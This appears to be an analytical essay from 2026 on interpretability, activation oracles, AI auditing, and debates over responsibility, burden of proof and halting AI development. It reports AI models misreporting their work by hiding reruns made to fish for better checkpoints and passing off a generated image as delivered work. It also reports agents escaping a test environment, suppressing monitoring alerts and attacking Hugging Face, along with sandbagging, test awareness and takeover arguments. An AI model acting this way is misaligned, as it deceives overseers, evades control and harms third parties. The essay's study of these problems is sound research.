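An oracle may appear to reveal what a model knows when it is only recovering the text the model was given, a problem called *text inversion*. If the target has just read a passage about Paris, the oracle might detect "Paris" in the activations and answer from general knowledge. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people and took activations from the prompt "My name is", followed by one of the names. When asked for that person's favourite food or sport, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the special training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles recover some knowledge that isn't in the text. But the open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle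 is mainly useful when a model won't answer honestly.

The oracles often guess wrong, and they aren't trained to express doubt. They also don't explain how they reached an answer. A correct answer about a secret word is evidence that the activations contain the word, much like a successful probe, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the word.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make the oracles less vague and less likely to invent things. New training questions brought the biggest single improvement. A language model split another model's chain of thought in two and wrote questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. Together with changes to the layers and other settings, these questions raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark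 from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers call the gain in capability marginal and say the new oracles still invent things frequently.

Asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers makes the remaining answers more reliable. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% of those answers were right, but they covered only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 secret words, an auditor would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and would miss about 280 words that the oracle could have named. This makes the method useful for finding leads but poorly suited to showing that a model has no secrets.

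Small choices in how an oracle is tested can change how accurate it appears. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Yet it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and scored by that probability, its AUROC was 0.83. The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and averaging the answers in case the oracle favoured the last option.

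An oracle can also fail in a subtler way if it learns from a model that is hiding something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts. It compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or from models with a secret word. An auditor would probably do better to train the oracle on an earlier, trusted version of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

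Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, the tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5, to eventually be a better starting point. One model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. The quality of the reconstruction gives an automatic score without labelled answers. But a description could score well and still contain false details if they don't hinder the reconstruction. Bauer and colleagues add that in many settings, people can learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

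### How far to trust an AI researcher

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

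An AI auditor that stops at its first explanation would miss the backup switch in Méloux and colleagues' example. One that can't tell which finding is important may bury it, which is a serious risk for investigators who rely on AI analysts, as METR did.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at ones that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that could easily occur in an audit. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

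Other errors look more deliberate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method. Both struggled and reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. If a useless method's results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result. In the earlier formula, this kind of reporting raises *c* and lowers *q*.

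A second model is useful as a checker only if its errors differ from those of the first. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more biased. A developer that uses one of its models to judge another should therefore test for leniency by having people or a competitor's model grade a sample of the same transcripts.

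Good presentation can mislead a judge too. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom. Its picture of the finished room looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model itself was crude and malformed. An explanation of a neural network can likewise be plausible without coming from the network. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

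When the model under audit is the most capable one available, a developer may not trust it to explain itself, and would then have to rely on an older, weaker model. Karvonen and colleagues avoided relying on a weaker model by using copies of the target. They cite work by Belinda Li and others, which found that models explain their own computations better than a different model can, although a different model can do it to some extent. This is a problem for auditors because the best explainer may share the target's faults. The AuditBench auditor, a small model, found some planted behaviours in a 70-billion-weight model, but this doesn't show how the success rate changes as the difference in capability grows.

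### Whether explanation or capability research gains more

Automation narrows the gap only if it speeds up explanation more than it speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Suppose AI systems can do a share *s* of some kind of research, and do it *k* times as fast as people. The overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI does its share of the work 10 times as fast as people in both capability research and interpretability. If AI can do 90% of capability research, because computers can score most of the results, that research goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI can do only 60% of interpretability, because people have to check the rest, interpretability goes 2.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2.5. But if researchers automated enough of the checking to raise AI's share to 95%, interpretability would go 6.9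 times as fast, a larger speedup than capability research gets. Automating more of the checking may therefore speed up interpretability more than making AI auditors faster would.

Interpretability could gain more, partly because many of its experiments need little computing power. An oracle took 10 GPU-hours to train, while Owen and Bye allowed each model 3,000 GPU-hours for one attempt at a new training method. Large training runs also take weeks or months, and AI can't shorten that wait by producing ideas faster. Inventing training methods has also proved hard to automate. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from a method developed by people, after adjusting for its slower training.

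So far, the evidence suggests that AI helps capabilities research more than interpretability. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly, while METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. In Epoch's studies, the models' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement, which interpretability needs at almost every step. But these are small samples of tasks, and none measures how much faster a team of interpretability researchers works with AI than without it.

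Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests one way to get better data. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Epoch proposes tracking the share of tasks that are automated and how much AI helps researchers with each one. Taking the same measurements for interpretability and auditing would allow a direct comparison with AI research. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark that covers both AI self-improvement and alignment, so a widening difference between those two scores would be an early sign that alignment work is falling behind. The best model scores only 12% overall, which leaves plenty of room to see a trend.

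A randomised trial would give more convincing evidence of whether AI helps people explain and audit models. Researchers could give teams the same circuits to explain or models to audit, let half the teams use AI, and measure the hours of human work per result that passes an independent check. Counting reports instead would make an AI that produces many wrong ones look useful.

Researchers could test whether weaker auditors can examine stronger models by planting the same behaviours in models of several capability levels and auditing each with auditors of several levels. If detection depends mainly on how capable the auditor is, developers can expect their audits to improve with every generation. If it depends on how far the auditor lags behind its target, audits will not improve as long as auditors and targets advance equally fast.

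## Which criticisms of AI development the evidence supports

Companies are releasing models without waiting for audits to improve, and critics object on several grounds. Some blame a company for one faulty product. Others object to building systems that nobody can explain, or want research into more capable AI to stop altogether. Others doubt that interpretability research will help. These criticisms need different kinds of evidence, so one can be right even if another is wrong.

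### Who is responsible when a model does harm

The case against a company is strongest when the harm is documented and the company's decisions contributed to it. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o without a test for flattery, and Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one trained to give up on impossible tasks. People can criticise these decisions without knowing how the models work internally.

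Gebru and Bender, who warned about documentation debt in 2021, argue in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (September 2026) that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They think it also helps the companies' marketing by making the software sound like an early form of general intelligence. They attribute the summer's break-ins to poor security and say that the AI companies' mathematical results were less novel than they looked.

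Good evidence supports the argument about blame. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its agents, and Anthropic's models were connected to the real internet while their hacking filters were off.

But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why they attacked anyone. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, the model acted against real targets without permission in about a fifth of its runs. A model without that tendency would have done no harm with the same access. This doesn't excuse the company, which has more reason to guard a system if it knows the system is dangerous.

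Gebru and Bender's doubts about AI's ability to do mathematics now look wrong. About a month after their essay, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This doesn't undermine their argument about blame, which doesn't depend on AI being weak.

People with very different views of AI's power can agree on this point. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, an essay on the writer Cal Newport's website, dismisses predictions of self-improving AI but calls OpenAI's experiments reckless. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, thinks the recent reports are a reason to be afraid and wants aggressive regulation.

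California took the question to court on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the picture of rogue AI as science fiction. Its lawyers nevertheless describe the models as very capable hackers. They allege that OpenAI:

- knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task;
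- deliberately left out safeguards while experimenting with them;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources;
- found out about the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

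Foreseeing an attack takes much less knowledge than explaining one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of trying to break into an outside system. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A company could therefore expect trouble without knowing which agent would cause it, or why. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real agents were not independent. They could exchange messages, so an attack that a few started could spread to hundreds.

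METR's investigation partly supports the state, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. But exchanging messages is very different from attacking another company, and warnings look clearer in hindsight. The court will have to establish what OpenAI's staff knew in June. OpenAI is right that other companies' models have done similar things, but a problem common across the industry is easier to foresee.

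Unfortunately, the suit may discourage companies from making disclosures the law doesn't require, if they expect to see them quoted in lawsuits. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

### Building first and explaining later

The objection to building systems without understanding them is older than today's language models. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy" in his acceptance speech for an award he and Ben Recht won at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the criticism as being that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly.

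In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. He pointed out that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that demanding theory first had already done damage. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would succeed, so the field abandoned them for more than ten years even though they often worked.

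The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and said they did not want the field to slow down. One of their examples was that changing the order in which a computer adds numbers can lead training to a very different result. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that trial and error is important, and wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what the experts had picked up by experience.

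LeCun was right that invention doesn't have to wait for theory. Developers built language models without a theory of how they work, and METR's measurements show how much they have achieved without one. The request for better experiments was also justified, and it applies to interpretability too. Eight years after the speech, Méloux and colleagues were still asking researchers to compare their results with those from a random network, which is a basic control.

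LeCun's examples are less reassuring about safety, because nobody can see that a model has no hidden tendency in the way that anyone could see a steam engine turn a wheel. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* makes a better comparison, to cryptography, which it also likens to alchemy in the days before the field had a theory. A cipher is secure if nobody can find a practical way to break it. Its inventor could try many attacks, fail each time and still be wrong about its security, just as a developer whose model has passed every test could still be wrong about its safety.

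### Opaque models in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program trained on data from one Florida county produced a model that was about as accurate with three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is:

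- a man aged 18–20;
- aged 21–23, with two or three earlier offences;
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences.

Simple models also give staff fewer chances to make data-entry errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could read the model if the company published it. Companies also keep some information about language models secret for commercial reasons, including the contents of their training data, and they could disclose it without any advance in interpretability.

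Rudin also distrusts explanations in general. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An explanation can also match a model's output while relying on different factors. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data Rudin has studied, so a rule based on race could imitate a model that never uses race.

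By August 2026, Rudin had a theory to support the examples. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin describes proofs that, under very general conditions, simple models will do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models fit the data about equally well, and some are usually simple.

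These results are good evidence about loans, arrests and many medical records, but not about everything a language model does. Nobody has a readable model that writes code nearly as well as the best unreadable ones, and Gao and colleagues' sparse models lost capability as they became easier to read. Rudin's argument therefore gives little reason to ban language models in general. It does apply to a bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications, since the bank could use a simple model instead.

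A common reply to Rudin is that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, a hospital should choose the most accurate diagnostic system available, because patients would suffer if it chose a less accurate one that was easier to understand.

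*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents both this argument and a rebuttal, which is that people often assume the results of a drug trial will hold outside the trial, but a machine learning model can do much worse even in another hospital in the same city. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate when they work with an opaque system.

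The comparison with medicine is weaker for language models. A drug can't detect that it is being tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. If AI companies did follow medicine's example, they would have to do more than they do now. Drug makers have to run trials before they can sell a drug, and about half of the drugs that reach the final stage fail there.

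### Stopping, steering or governing use

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want the world to stop developing more capable AI. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Training produces systems that nobody understands.
2. A capable enough system made this way will pursue aims that its developers didn't choose.
3. It would be able to kill everyone in pursuit of those aims, and probably would.
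4. Nobody will learn to prevent this in time if development continues.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure. They also guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be.

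The high end of that guess is 100 times the low end, so it is a very rough estimate. But the evidence clearly supports the claim that nobody fully understands these systems. It also supports a weaker version of the claim about aims, because models have learned to flatter users, cheat on tests and attack systems they had no permission to touch. Researchers have seen these tendencies in particular situations but haven't shown that they amount to a lasting aim that a model would pursue everywhere. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. The prediction that everyone would die concerns systems more powerful than any researchers have studied, so no experiment has tested it directly.

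Amodei agrees that developers don't understand their models well enough but would rather steer the technology than stop it. Anthropic's experiments with training data show that steering can work, at least on tests, but the company knew what to correct because earlier tests had exposed the problem. Trial and error works as long as people can recover from the errors. Amodei believes the right choices can keep the risks very small, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect an error that nobody survives. Past incidents can't settle this disagreement, because people recovered from all of them.

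In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a transformative technology but not as superintelligence. They would govern its use and effects, much as governments do with other technologies, rather than try to control research.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this approach, since ordinary precautions such as better isolation and hacking filters would have prevented much of the trouble. They also show that regulating products is not enough. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that apply only once customers are using a model would have come too late, so rules on "use" also have to cover what companies do with their models internally.

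### Whether interpretability research is worth pursuing

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside AI models is misguided. They see a large network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour depends on too many small interactions to explain in a way a person could understand. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activations.

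A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. The text of a long book takes up about one megabyte, so a book-length explanation of the model would be about 200,000 times smaller than the model itself.

Gross and colleagues' proofs support this criticism, because even for tiny models, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. But an explanation can be both short and accurate if it covers only one behaviour, as with the circuit for closing quotation marks. This also partly answers Rudin, because a faithful explanation of one behaviour can be simpler than the whole model.

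Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative has a mixed record. Subtracting a single direction exposed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, but in *AxBench* this kind of steering worked far less well than a prompt. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model soon, which Google DeepMind's team has also given up for now, but much weaker against attempts to explain particular behaviours.

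Neither black-box nor white-box methods detect deception reliably. People who favour interpretability often argue that developers need white-box methods for this, because a capable model could fake good behaviour much more easily than it could fake its own activations. But the probes for deception in the sandbagging game also responded to harmless double negatives, and Anthropic learned more about Mythos 5 by rerunning it than by reading its activations.

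Neel Nanda doubts that anyone will ever be able to read a model's thoughts reliably. This is a reason to combine interpretability with other methods, but not to abandon it. Combining methods helps only if they miss different models. If 5% of dangerous models can get past every check, the developer will miss at least 5% however many checks it adds. White-box methods such as interpretability are most useful if they catch some of the models that all the other methods would miss.

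The strongest reply to this pessimism is that young fields are hard to forecast. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers might find methods that people haven't thought of, although someone would still have to check their work.

Exaggerating progress in interpretability can also do harm. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Nanda said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted it wasn't true.

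Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research and would like to see someone spend a billion dollars on it. They describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, in which a language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model had previously responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that fixing a comparable mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that people who can read a model's internal computations can't necessarily change them as they wish.

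### Who should bear the burden of proof

Poor understanding of a model limits what both critics and developers can claim about it. It doesn't prove that the model has hidden aims. The auditors in the sandbagging game were 95% sure that Yew was underperforming on purpose, and they were wrong. Developers also can't conclude from a clean audit that a model is safe. By the earlier calculation, if there were a 10% chance that a model had a hidden tendency, a clean result from an audit that catches 75% of such tendencies would lower that chance only to about 3%.

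Whether 3% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a harmless model, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. On average, releasing it does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

With *p* at 10%, release is worthwhile if the loss would be less than 9 times the benefit. With *p* at 3%, the limit rises to about 32 times, so the audit has justified releasing some models that it would have been wrong to release before. But if the loss could be 1,000 times the benefit, *p* has to be below about 0.1%. Getting there from a 10% suspicion would take an audit that catches more than 99% of dangerous models. By the rule of three, auditors would have to examine about 300 models with planted behaviours and miss none to demonstrate even a 99% detection rate,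 and no published test has come close to this.

Audits can also become inadequate without getting any worse. If the next generation of models could do ten times as much damage for the same benefit, the acceptable probability of danger would fall roughly tenfold, and an audit that was good enough for the old models might be too weak for the new ones.

Whether the formula supports Yudkowsky and Soares depends on the size of *p*. If *L* is the death of everyone, even a very small *p* seems too high, but stopping AI development would also do harm, such as delaying or preventing medical treatments. We can't tell from our lack of understanding whether *p* is 10% or one in a billion.

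When neither side can prove its case, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which a company would have to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, so this rule would probably keep opaque models out of such decisions almost entirely. Proving that a language model has no dangerous tendencies is hard for the same reason, and a law that demanded such proof would in practice be a ban. Some critics want a ban, and they should argue for it openly.

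Rudin also proposed a weaker requirement, that companies introducing opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Regulators could adapt this for audits by requiring developers that want to rely on a clean audit to publish how often their auditors catch planted behaviours and how often they wrongly flag harmless models. Developers would not have to prove that a behaviour is absent, and outsiders could estimate how reliable a clean audit is.

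Developers should bear the burden of proof because they hold the weights, the training data and the records of what their models did. Even METR couldn't rerun the research model from the Hugging Face attack, and an outside critic would have had less access. Requiring critics to prove a model dangerous would also reward companies for keeping this evidence to themselves.

Developers also profit while other people bear much of the risk. Rudin notes that a prisoner could serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the score would be unaffected. California Attorney General Bonta's office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its announcement of the suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

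Critics who want to halt all capability research should have to justify that too, because a halt would harm people who had no part in the decision. They should say how likely they think a disaster is, why, and what evidence would persuade them to let research resume, though they can't be expected to prove that a disaster will happen.
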